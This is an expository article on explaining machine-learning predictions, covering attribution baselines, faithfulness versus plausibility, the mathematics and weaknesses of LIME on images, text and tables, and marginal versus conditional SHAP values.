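# Explaining the predictions of image, text and tabular models, and the limits of explanations based on correlation

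## What an explanation of a prediction can be about

Machine-learning models sort photographs, rate the mood of written reviews and score credit applications. Most do this through calculations too large for a person to follow. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to give reasons for what these models output.

A model is a function f that turns an input x into a score f(x). The input can be a photograph (a grid of pixel values), a film review, or a loan application stored as one row of a table. The score might be 0.93 for "this is a dog", 0.80 for "this review is positive" or 0.10 for "this applicant will repay". When a model chooses among several classes, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes f to be the score for one of them. A local explanation accounts for one such score, while a global explanation describes how the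 model behaves across a whole dataset.

### Units, attributions and baselines

Most local explanations divide the input into parts, called units, and give each unit a number that expresses how much it counted towards the output. A unit might be the region of the photograph that holds the dog's head, the word "superb" in the review, or the salary column in the loan application. The whole set of numbers is called an attribution. For the review "A slow start, but the ending is superb", an attribution might give "superb" +0.4 and "slow" −0.1.

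Such numbers measure a difference from a baseline. The baseline is whatever stands in for a unit when the method treats that unit as absent, such as grey pixels over the dog's head, the review without the word "superb", or an average salary in place of the applicant's own. Most additive methods divide f(x) − f(x′) among the units, where x′ is the baseline version of the whole input.

The choice of baseline can change which feature appears to matter most. Suppose a loan model adds 0.01 to the score for every £1,000 of salary and subtracts 0.10 for every missed payment. An applicant with a salary of £20,000 and three missed payments scores 0.10. The average applicant earns £30,000, has missed one payment and scores 0.40. Against that baseline, salary accounts for −0.10 of the gap and missed payments for −0.20, so missed payments look like the main reason for the low score. The average successful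 applicant earns £45,000, has also missed one payment and scores 0.55. Against this baseline, salary accounts for −0.25 and missed payments still for −0.20, so salary looks like the main reason. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, but they compare the applicant with different groups. This is why Sarpong and Commey maintain that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that anyone who publishes an attribution should report them.

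Withholding a unit is also difficult, because most models need every input to run. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 published methods that simulate the removal instead. Three choices define each method: how it removes units, which behaviour of the model it tracks (such as the score for one class or the size of the error), and how it summarises the results.

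### Photographs, text and tables

The same method can mean different things on different data, since the units differ, and so does the meaning of taking one away.

| | Natural unit | What removal means | Can a reader judge the result by eye? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | A region; single pixels mean little | Painting over, blurring or filling in the region | Easily, as to whether the region shows the right object |
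| Film review | A word or phrase | Deleting, masking or rewriting it | Partly; the words are readable, but their effect depends on order and grammar |
| Loan application | A column | Substituting a typical value, or averaging over many values from the data | Only with knowledge of the subject and of how the columns relate |

Image methods usually group pixels into regions and then paint a region black or grey, blur it, or have a generative model fill it in to match the surroundings. Blurring removes less than it appears to, because the blurred picture still depends on the original pixels, as Covert and colleagues point out, and a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible. A grey square hides the region completely, but it also adds a hard-edged shape that may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If the model's score for "dog" falls when a grey square covers the dog,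 the cause may be either the missing dog or the added square.

Words are more natural units than pixels because they have meanings of their own, but a word's effect depends on the words around it. In "the ending is not bad", deleting "not" reverses the judgement, and deleting "bad" leaves a fragment. Neither deletion isolates what one word contributes, because the mild praise comes from the two words together. A paraphrase can serve as the baseline instead, which keeps the grammar intact but changes several words at once.

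In tabular data, columns have names and meanings, and the data supply plausible replacement values. But columns are correlated. Salary is related to income tax, rent and postcode, so replacing a salary with the average while leaving the tax bill unchanged may describe a person who could not exist. One response is to treat related columns as a single unit. *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this, but its method ranks features over a whole dataset and does not explain one applicant's score.

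### Faithfulness and plausibility

The explanations in the last column of the table may be convincing without being accurate. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reaches its output. Researchers had often conflated the two. A heat map that highlights the dog's face is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the score came from the lawn behind the dog. The same is true of an explanation that highlights "superb" in a review when the score depended on the review's length, or one that attributes a refusal to salary when it was based on the postcode.

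Looking at an explanation tests only whether it is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a person who could tell by inspection whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that a useful explanation can be entirely unfaithful. Their example is a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

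There is still no agreed direct measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the existing tests as proxies based on different assumptions and notes that their results can vary by model or task.

### Explanations that rest on correlation

A correlation-based explanation accounts for a model's output by identifying what correlates with that output across inputs similar to the original. These similar inputs come from one of two sources.

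Generated neighbours are copies of the input with parts switched off or values changed. LIME, a widely used method, makes many such copies and fits a simple model to the original model's scores for them. Retrieved neighbours are real examples, usually from the training data, that are similar to the input by some measure. They might be other photographs of dogs on lawns, or past applicants with similar salaries and debts.

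What the correlation can show depends on whether the neighbours are generated or retrieved. With generated neighbours, the experimenter decides what changes. If two forms differ only in the salary entry and the model scores them differently, the salary entry caused the difference in score, though the forms may be ones that no real person would submit. Retrieved neighbours are realistic, but they differ from the input in many ways at once. Past applicants with higher salaries may also be older and have longer credit histories, and comparing scores alone doesn't show which of these differences affected the score.

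*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to estimate how much a concept in a restaurant review, such as the ambiance, changes a model's prediction. In the first, a language model rewrites the review to change the ambiance while keeping fixed the confounding concepts, which could distort the comparison. The second, matching, searches for a real review that has a different ambiance but resembles the original in the confounding concepts. Across 24 such changes and five models, the rewrites gave strong explanations. Matching also did well and ran up to a thousand times faster. Averaging over several similar reviews instead of using one improved every method tested.

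Gat and colleagues call a method order-faithful if, whenever it ranks one concept's effect on the model above another's, the true effect is larger. They proved that methods that approximate a controlled change have this property. Methods that only process observed data can lack it, because a hidden common cause can reverse the true order of two effects without changing the data or, therefore, the explanation. The guarantee depends on the causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect which, that the researchers have to supply, and on rewrites or matches that respect it.

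Concern about correlation in automated explanations is older than most of this work. Richard Mallah compiled the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* in January 2017 for one of the institute's conferences. In a short entry on "causal accounting", *The Landscape* notes that automated reports on events often give correlations among factors, and it calls for methods that separate correlation from causation. It adds that this may be impossible where a system's model of the world is too small or badly structured.

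### Four claims that readers merge

"The model refused the loan because of the salary" can mean any of the following:

- The score changes when someone alters the salary on this form.
- The model relies on salary in the applications that the bank really receives.
- Particular past loans in the training data caused this score.
- A higher salary makes people likelier to repay.

Each needs its own evidence, and one can hold while another fails.

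Running the model on an altered input shows whether the score responds to that alteration, but not what the model relies on in ordinary use. If a photograph shows two dogs, greying out either one may leave the score for "dog" unchanged because the other is still there. A method that removes one region at a time would then assign no importance to either dog. The opposite error is also possible, since a strange combination of salary and tax may change the score in a way that no genuine application would. Finding information about a feature inside the model is not enough to show that the model relies on it either, because, as Gat and colleagues stress, a model can encode many features that play no part in its decisions.

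Correlated columns make it especially hard to tell what a model relies on. If a model uses salary but ignores rent, rent will still correlate with the score across real applicants. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether rent deserves any credit depends on the purpose of the explanation. An attribution that is true to the model gives rent no credit, while one that is true to the data may give it some, because rent carries information about salary. They worked through examples from credit-risk modelling and biological discovery and found that a different choice suited each. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites evidence that explanations can make a model appear to depend on race when it depends on age, because the two correlate in the data.

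An explanation can also be about the training examples that shaped the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, from data attribution, which scores training examples by their effect on the model. *MAGIC* (2025) describes a process of choosing the training data, running the learning algorithm and evaluating the trained model. Data attribution predicts how the evaluation result would change if the training data were different, and an example's influence is the size of the change due to that example. A training example can closely resemble the input and still have little influence. For instance, a past applicant may match the present one in every column, but removing that applicant's record and retraining might not change the score, because hundreds of similar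 records remain.

What causes repayment is a question about people and money, and the model is at best indirect evidence on it. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a feature X on an outcome Y as E[Y | do(X = +1)] − E[Y | do(X = −1)], the average outcome if someone set the feature to a high value minus the average outcome if someone set it to a low one. The paper compares this quantity with SHAP, an attribution method built on Shapley values (a unit's average contribution over all orders of adding the units). The two measures disagreed in both directions, as the loan case illustrates. Calls from debt collectors would predict default very well, but they are a consequence of it, and blocking the calls would not get anyone's loan repaid. Education might raise repayment entirely by raising salary. It would then add little to a model that already has the salary column,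 so it would receive a low attribution despite its real effect.

Estimating such effects from a table of past records requires assumptions about how the data arose. Flaxman and colleagues built their assumptions into a network by training it on artificial datasets with known causes. On new datasets of the same kinds, its estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.95 for simple linear systems and 0.74 when a hidden common cause was present. A baseline using plain correlations reached 0.62 and 0.60. The gain is considerable, but because the test datasets came from the same families as the training ones, we can't tell from these results how the network would perform on a bank's records, where nobody knows the true causes.

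*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) observes that a bank's loan model is the mechanism by which the bank decides. "A higher salary on the form would have got the loan approved" is therefore a true causal statement about the world as well as about the model, but it implies nothing about whether a higher salary would help this person repay. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) warns that advice based on a model's correlations can lead people to make changes that don't affect the outcome they care about.

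People do treat explanations of a model's prediction as explanations of what causes the outcome. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people how a friend called Tom might raise his salary. Some also read explanations of an AI system's salary prediction, one of which was that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had owned an office plant. These readers were more willing to recommend the changes described in the explanations than people who saw only the prediction, although they did not rate the features as better predictors. In a second experiment, a note that AI systems capture correlations, which need not be causal, weakened the effect. Both experiments used explanations written for the study, so they show how readily people draw the causal inference, but not how often they do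 so with real systems. Interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of what end users want from explanations, had similar results. Participants looked for features they could control and tended to assume, without evidence, that changing them would change the outcome.

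## Altering the input and watching the output

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the method of generated neighbours mentioned above. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for text and images, and the public software later gained a version for tables. LIME is "model-agnostic" because it uses only a model's inputs and output scores, not its internals, so it works on a neural network, a random forest or a commercial service whose code is secret.

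### LIME on a photograph

The image version has five steps.

1. LIME divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. There are often between 60 and 100 of them, and they serve as the units.
2. It makes altered copies. For each copy it tosses a fair coin for every region and, on tails, paints the region over with the region's own average colour. A row of ones and zeros, z, records which regions are on and which are off.
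3. It runs the model on every copy and notes the score, y.
4. It gives each copy a weight, π, which is higher the more of the photograph remains.
5. It fits a linear surrogate that predicts y from z. The coefficients of the surrogate are the attribution.

The last step chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

The sum runs over the copies, β·zᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for copy i (including a constant term), and λ‖β‖² is a penalty on large coefficients. The weight is πᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2ν²), where dᵢ = 1 − √(share of regions still on). The bandwidth ν sets how fast the weight falls as more regions are turned off.

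Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, analysed the software at its default settings: 1,000 copies, mean-colour replacement, a bandwidth of 0.25 and a penalty of λ = 1. The penalty has little effect because there are so many more copies than regions. The software usually highlights the five regions with the largest positive coefficients.

Fair coins rarely produce copies that differ only slightly from the original, which is what "local" suggests. With 100 regions, about 96% of the copies have between 40 and 60 regions missing. The weights do little to correct this. A copy with 40 missing regions gets a weight of 0.67 and one with 60 gets 0.34, which lowers the average number of missing regions only from 50 to about 49. LIME's explanation of a photograph therefore summarises how the model scores versions of it with about half the picture painted over. *GLIME*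 (2023), which proposes a different way of sampling, makes the same criticism and notes earlier findings that LIME often approximates a model's global behaviour.

### What the score measures

The formula becomes much simpler if the bandwidth is so wide that every copy has a weight of 1, and if the penalty is negligible. What remains is an ordinary linear regression of the model's output on the switches. Because LIME tosses a separate coin for each region, the switches are uncorrelated, and each coefficient is the same as it would be in a regression on that switch alone:

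βⱼ = Cov(f, zⱼ) / Var(zⱼ)

The variance of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1, is 1/4. The covariance is E[f·zⱼ] − E[f]·E[zⱼ], which equals ½E[f | unit j on] − ½E[f]. Dividing one by the other gives

βⱼ = 2(E[f | unit j on] − E[f])

Each unit is on in half the copies, so E[f] lies midway between the average output with the unit on and the average with it off. The score is therefore the first average minus the second. A LIME explanation is literally based on correlation, measured across altered copies of one photograph.

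Garreau and Mardaoui derive the same limit from an exact formula that holds for any bandwidth, and they prove that LIME's coefficients converge to the formula's values as the number of copies grows. Their proof requires an impractically large number of copies, since that number contains the factor e^(4/ν²), which is e^64 at the default bandwidth. In their experiments on simple models, however, 1,000 copies were enough to match the formula closely.

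### Units that act together

A single number per unit loses information when units work in combination. Suppose two models read the same scanned contract, which has two signatures, each in its own region. One model outputs 1 if both signatures are present. The other looks for half-signed contracts and outputs 1 if exactly one is present. Four combinations are equally likely among the copies:

| First signature | Second signature | "Fully signed" model | "Half-signed" model |
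|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 1 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 | 1 |
| Off | On | 0 | 1 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The "fully signed" model outputs 1 for a quarter of all copies and for half of those with a given signature on. Each signature therefore scores 2(1/2 − 1/4) = 1/2, which seems a fair division. The "half-signed" model outputs 1 for half of all copies and also for half of those with a given signature on, so each signature scores 2(1/2 − 1/2) = 0, even though the two together fully determine the output. More copies would not help, because LIME's scores converge to 0.

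LIME also gives each signature a score of 2(1 − 3/4) = 1/2 if the model outputs 1 when *at least* one signature is present, so a score of 1/2 doesn't show whether both signatures are necessary or either is enough. LIME still improves on removing one region at a time, which would give neither signature any credit when either is enough, as with the two dogs earlier.

If an output needs p units together, LIME gives each of them a score of 2(1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1). (Garreau and Mardaoui give about 1/2^p, but their general formula leads to 1/2^(p−1), which also agrees with their result that a single decisive region scores 1.) If five regions are needed together, each scores 1/16 and the total is 5/16, although painting over all five lowers the output by 1. Unlike Shapley values, LIME scores need not add up to the change they explain.

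A poor fit gives some warning that a surrogate is unreliable. In these examples, the surrogate accounts for two thirds of the variation in the "fully signed" model's output and none of the variation in the "half-signed" model's. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a linear surrogate may fail where a model is strongly non-linear, and suggested estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. They also pointed out that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no choice of regions to switch on and off will let a surrogate reveal the reason, because the sepia tone is in all of them.

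### Deleting words

For text, the units are the distinct words of the document. When LIME switches a word off, it deletes every occurrence, so each word gets a single score for the whole document. In "the plot is not good but the music is good", LIME cannot score the two uses of "good" separately.

As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, LIME first draws the number of words to delete from each copy of the text, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words. This makes the presence of one word correlated with the presence of another. A copy that keeps "superb" has probably lost few words, so it has probably kept "slow" as well. In a long text, two given words are both present in about a third of the copies, compared with a quarter if independent fair coin flips decided which words to keep.

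The formula from the previous pages therefore needs a correction. With a wide bandwidth, a word's score is roughly proportional to the average output when that word is present, minus the typical average when other words are present. The subtraction cancels the advantage every word gets from appearing in copies with fewer words removed.

LIME gives reassuring results for simple models. Mardaoui and Garreau consider a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words clearly positive scores and all others scores near zero. In a long review with a wide bandwidth, their formulas imply scores of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two. For a linear model based on word frequencies, a word's score is about 1.36 times its coefficient in the model times its frequency in the review, with the frequency adjusted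 to favour rare words.

The bandwidth is more troubling. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth, and a reader who sees only the highlighted words cannot tell that another choice would have reversed the effect of one of them.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of messages kept back for testing. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training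 data but is not what the task is about. Measuring accuracy did not reveal the shortcut because the test messages had the same pattern.

### Resampling columns

In a table, LIME switches a column off by giving it a different value. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe the default procedure for numerical columns. The software divides each column into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. To make a copy, it picks a bin at random for every column and draws a value from a bell curve fitted to the data in that bin and cut off at the bin's edges. A switch counts as on if the new value falls in the same bin as the applicant's own. Each unit of the explanation is therefore a range, such as "salary between £18,000 and £27,000".

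With p bins, each switch is on with probability 1/p, and the same derivation as for images gives a score of p/(p − 1) × (E[f | own bin] − E[f]). This equals the model's average output when the column is in the applicant's bin minus its average output when the column is in any other bin.

Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME gives a score of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any column the model does not use. In Chen and colleagues' terms, LIME is true to the model here rather than to the data. For linear models, each column's score is also proportional to the model's coefficient for that column.

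Most of the problems come from the bins. Suppose that salaries are spread evenly from £0 to £50,000 and that a linear loan model adds 0.01 to its output for every £1,000. The salary score is then 0.01 times the gap, in thousands of pounds, between the average of the applicant's bin and the average of the other bins. An applicant on £26,000 is in the third of four bins, which averages £31,250, while the others average about £22,900, so salary scores +0.083. An applicant on £24,000 is in the second bin, and salary scores −0.083. If the same model is explained with five bins, both applicants fall in the middle bin, which has the same average as the others, and salary scores 0. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in an experiment with a ten-column linear model, where moving from four bins to five brought every score close to zero.

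They identify several related problems:

- Two applicants who share a bin in every column get the same explanation, even if the model scores them differently.
- A column can receive a large score although the model's output is flat around the applicant, because the output rises somewhere far away that happens to share the applicant's bin in that column. This matters less in tables with many columns.
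- For non-linear models the sign of a score can depend on the bandwidth, as it can for text. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large one and consider the default for tables satisfactory.

### What random switching buys

Real examples would need no paint, deletions or bins. But features go together in real examples, and random switching breaks that link.

Suppose that, of 100 real photographs of animals, 45 show both snow and a wolf-like muzzle, 45 show neither, 5 show only the snow and 5 show only the muzzle. A model outputs "wolf" whenever there is snow and ignores the animal. (Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier with this fault to see whether people would notice.) Of the 50 photographs with the muzzle, 45 also have snow, so the model outputs "wolf" for 90% of them. Of the 50 without the muzzle, 5 have snow, so it outputs "wolf" for 10%. The covariance between muzzle and output,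 divided by the variance of the muzzle, is 0.8. Anyone who compared these photographs would conclude that the muzzle matters a great deal to the model.

We can take one photograph that has both the muzzle and the snow, and make copies in which each feature is kept or removed at random. Half of the copies with the muzzle have snow, and so do half of the copies without the muzzle. The model outputs "wolf" for 50% of each group, so the muzzle's effect is 0. It outputs "wolf" for every copy with snow and for none without it, so the snow's effect is 1.

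Both calculations use the same formula, but in the real photographs the muzzle appears along with the places where wolves live, while in the copies a coin flip determines whether it appears. Randomised medical trials rely on the same principle. When chance decides who gets the drug, the patients' other characteristics cannot explain a difference in recovery.

A regression on both features could also give the right answer from the real photographs, but it would depend entirely on the ten that show only one of the features. Someone would first have to think of recording which photographs contain snow. If snow and muzzle always appeared together, no analysis of the real photographs could separate their effects on the model.

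All this assumes that switching the snow off removes it from the image, which LIME's default setting may not do. By default, LIME replaces a patch with its average colour. For a patch of even white snow, that colour is white, so the replacement changes almost nothing and the snow would score close to 0. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that, for linear image models, a region's score is the sum over its pixels of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. A region identical to its replacement therefore scores 0, whatever coefficients the model gives its pixels.

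### Copies unlike any real input

Breaking the links between features produces impossible combinations, like the mismatched salary and tax bill described earlier. Garreau and von Luxburg stress that LIME draws each column of a table separately, so even a strong correlation in the data disappears in the copies. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's main weaknesses and warns that it can make explanations inconsistent.

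Training gives a model little guidance on how to score altered inputs that differ from real data, and bad actors could exploit this. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) cites work in which LIME gave innocuous explanations of biased classifiers because its altered copies of the input differed from real data. A lender's model might, for example, discriminate on genuine forms and apply a harmless rule to any form that looked artificial. Nearly all of LIME's copies would look artificial, so the explanation would describe the harmless rule.

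One remedy for images is to fill each missing region with something plausible. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested eight plain-colour fillings on a photograph that a model had classified as a band-aid. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them. Plain colours fail when they resemble what they cover, or when the outline of the painted area reveals the object. Their method, LILI, uses a generative model to paint in a likely background, and it ranked the band-aid first.

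LILI's copies were also much closer to real photographs than LIME's mean-colour copies, scoring 6.7 against 30.5 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of images. An earlier method that used an older generative model scored 56.5, worse than plain colour, so using a generative model to fill regions doesn't guarantee realism. On a proxy for explanation quality, LILI's average gain over LIME was small relative to the variation between images.

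Generated fillings can also restore what LIME was supposed to remove. In one photograph, a thin edge of some rose hips remained visible around the masked area, and the generator redrew the fruit until Lindl and colleagues enlarged the mask by a few pixels. The filling also depends on which other regions are missing, so a region that is "off" can look different from one copy to the next. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* cautions that an image can look natural to a person and still lie outside the range of the model's training data.

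Deleting words from a text can make it ungrammatical, as when "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad", an example from *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). Paraphrasing the whole sentence keeps it fluent but changes several things at once. *LIME-LLM* instead keeps some words unchanged and has a language model fill only the gaps left by the others. It makes 20 copies of each text, and the language model tries to preserve the classifier's label in half of them and reverse it in the other half.

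The evaluation of LIME-LLM used 150 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and compared the method's word scores with the words that human annotators had marked as important. On film reviews, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That was 34% higher than LIME, while a method based on free paraphrase scored 0.439. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness. LIME-LLM tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model uses the label to choose replacements, so some of the agreement may reflect what the language model has learned about reviews rather than how the classifier works.

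### Repeated runs and newer versions

Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same input can give different answers. For an image and a wide bandwidth, if the part of the output that the surrogate cannot fit has a standard deviation of 0.2, then 1,000 copies leave each coefficient with a standard error of about 0.013. Two regions whose true scores are 0.05 and 0.04 will therefore often swap places. Halving the error takes four times as many copies.

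The choice of units also matters. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed between runs (1 means identical rankings). Agreement was 0.43 when the units were superpixels found by Quickshift, LIME's default method, and 0.93 when they were boxes around pieces of text.

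A plain grid of 16 rectangles, which ignores the layout of the page, scored even higher than the text boxes, at 0.98. Finer divisions of the page did worse. Much of the stability seems to come from having few units, presumably because there are fewer coefficients to estimate from the same copies. The text boxes did better than the grid when Telnoff and colleagues removed or restored the highest-ranked regions and watched the classifier's score. Explanations based on text boxes also exposed a known shortcut in this dataset, identification codes printed on the pages, which explanations based on superpixels often obscured. A code in its own box can receive its own score, while a superpixel may cut it up or merge it with its surroundings.

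On ordinary photographs, Lindl and colleagues found much better agreement for LIME with superpixels, 0.89 over ten runs. But they used a different statistic and compared only the ten most important regions, where the differences between scores are largest. LILI had slightly lower agreement, 0.85, and took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4.

*GLIME* attributes part of the instability to the weights. If nearly all copies have tiny weights, the penalty term outweighs the data in the regression, and LIME needs a great many copies to produce a stable explanation. *GLIME* instead makes closer copies more likely to be sampled, so it needs far fewer. The problem depends on how the software measures distance. With the image defaults described above, a typical copy has a weight of about 0.5, but a narrower bandwidth can push the weights close to zero.

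Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued nearly 50 variants of LIME by the problem each addresses and the step it changes. Some keep the random copies and alter the regression. BayLIME adds prior knowledge, OptiLIME chooses the bandwidth automatically, and QLIME fits a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. S-LIME estimates how many copies it takes to get a stable answer. Others choose the copies differently. *ABLE* (2025), for instance, builds its local model from pairs of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to change a model's output.

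DLIME groups the training data into clusters and uses real examples from the cluster nearest to the input, instead of randomly altered copies. This removes much of the randomness between runs, as well as the strange combinations of values. But because DLIME no longer varies each feature independently at random, it loses the protection against correlated features. In the wolf example, its neighbours would be real photographs, in which snow and muzzle nearly always appear together.

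*ABLE* says a useful local explanation needs both stability and fidelity. An explanation is stable if it changes little with a new random seed or a slight change to the input, and it has fidelity if the surrogate matches the model near the input. A stable explanation can still lack fidelity. LIME's scores for the "half-signed" model are perfectly stable in the limit but carry no information about the model. In the document experiments, the surrogate accounted for 22% to 57% of the variation in the classifier's output, depending on the units, and the grid reached only 51% despite being very repeatable.

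It is hard to say which variant of LIME is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods, and many papers compared their version only with the original.

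## Explaining a prediction from a table

LIME replaces the columns of a table independently of one another and fits a regression to the model's outputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in 2017. It also withholds columns and records the model's output, but it uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the prediction among the columns. SHAP is now the usual way to explain predictions from tables. Its results depend heavily on what replaces a withheld column.

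### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley devised the rule in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. To apply it to a loan application, start with an empty form and reveal the columns one at a time, in random order. Each column gets credit for the change in the expected output when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

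M is the number of columns, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out column j. The term v(S) is the output someone would expect if they knew only the columns in S. The fraction is the share of column orderings in which exactly the columns in S come before j.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule with four properties, which Olsen and Christensen (2026) list in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output expected from an empty form. Two columns that always make the same difference get the same score. A column that never makes a difference gets zero. If v is a weighted sum of several games, the scores are the same weighted sum of the scores in those games.

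Because of the first property, five units that an output needs together get 1/5 each, where LIME gave them 1/16.

But the proof takes v as given. A loan model needs a value in every column, so someone has to decide how to fill in the columns outside S.

### Two ways to fill in a column

Marginal filling-in draws the missing values from the whole dataset, regardless of the known ones, while conditional filling-in draws them from the values that usually accompany the known ones. If the rent on the form is high, the marginal method can still fill in any salary in the data, but the conditional method mostly fills in high salaries.

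Suppose a model reads salary (x₁) and rent (x₂) but simply outputs the salary, so f = x₁. Both columns have a standard normal distribution, which means that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and their correlation is 0.8. An applicant has a value of 1 in both columns. The expected outputs are:

| Known columns | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Salary | 1 | 1 |
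| Rent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only in the third row. People whose rent is one standard deviation above the mean have, on average, salaries 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. Only the conditional method takes this into account.

Two columns have two possible orders, so each score is the average of two changes. Under marginal filling-in, salary gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 and rent gets ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0. Under conditional filling-in, salary gets ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6 and rent gets ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4. The conditional method gives 40% of the credit to a column the model never uses.

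The contrast is sharper for an applicant with an average salary and the same high rent. The output is 0, which is the average, and both marginal scores are 0. The conditional scores are −0.4 for salary and +0.4 for rent, because the high rent raises the expected output and the average salary brings it back down to 0.

Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued for marginal filling-in in 2020. The entries on a form are inputs to a calculation, and anyone can change one entry without changing the others. The relationship between rent and salary among real people doesn't affect how the model would respond to that change. Marginal filling-in simulates this kind of change, so a column the model ignores always gets a score of zero.

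The drawback is that the model has to score forms that hardly anyone would submit. For example, a model might behave oddly whenever salary and rent lie more than three standard deviations apart. With the correlation of 0.8, this applies to about one real applicant in 500,000, but to about one in 30 if we shuffle the rent column so that everyone gets somebody else's rent. The explanation may then reflect behaviour that the bank will almost never see.

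Kjersti Aas and colleagues argued for the conditional version in 2021 because it keeps to combinations of values that occur in the data. It also shows what we can learn about the output from each column, which is a different question from the one the marginal version answers. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, works on the conditional version but declines to call it the only defensible one, because the two versions measure different things. Chen and colleagues describe marginal scores as true to the model and conditional scores as true to the data. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the columns are independent.

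Both the conditional and marginal versions are called SHAP. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Lundberg and Lee proposed the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one, which was easier to compute. Olsen and Christensen describe the conditional version as standard, but according to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular implementation for models built from decision trees, use marginal filling-in by default. Specialised packages such as shapr compute conditional scores. If a SHAP chart doesn't state which version was used, readers have to guess what its scores mean.

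### The cost of conditional scores

Conditional scores take a lot of computation because they require a separate estimate of v for every set of columns, and a table with 14 columns has 16,384 sets. One way to estimate v is to train a second model that predicts the loan model's output from only the columns in the set, which can mean training thousands of models.

Olsen and Christensen tried to avoid this with TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial tables. It makes predictions for a new table without further training. They tested it on five real datasets. The true conditional scores for these are unknown, so they measured the average squared gap between the model's full output and the estimate from some of the columns. Even perfect estimates would leave a gap, since the values in some columns do not determine the rest.

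On an eight-column dataset of abalone measurements, TabPFN's best gap was 1.142, compared with 1.180 for the best earlier method. TabPFN took about four minutes on a graphics processor, while the earlier method took 12 hours without one. Treating the columns as independent left a gap of 9.144. The measurements are very highly correlated, so the choice between marginal and conditional filling-in makes a large difference here.

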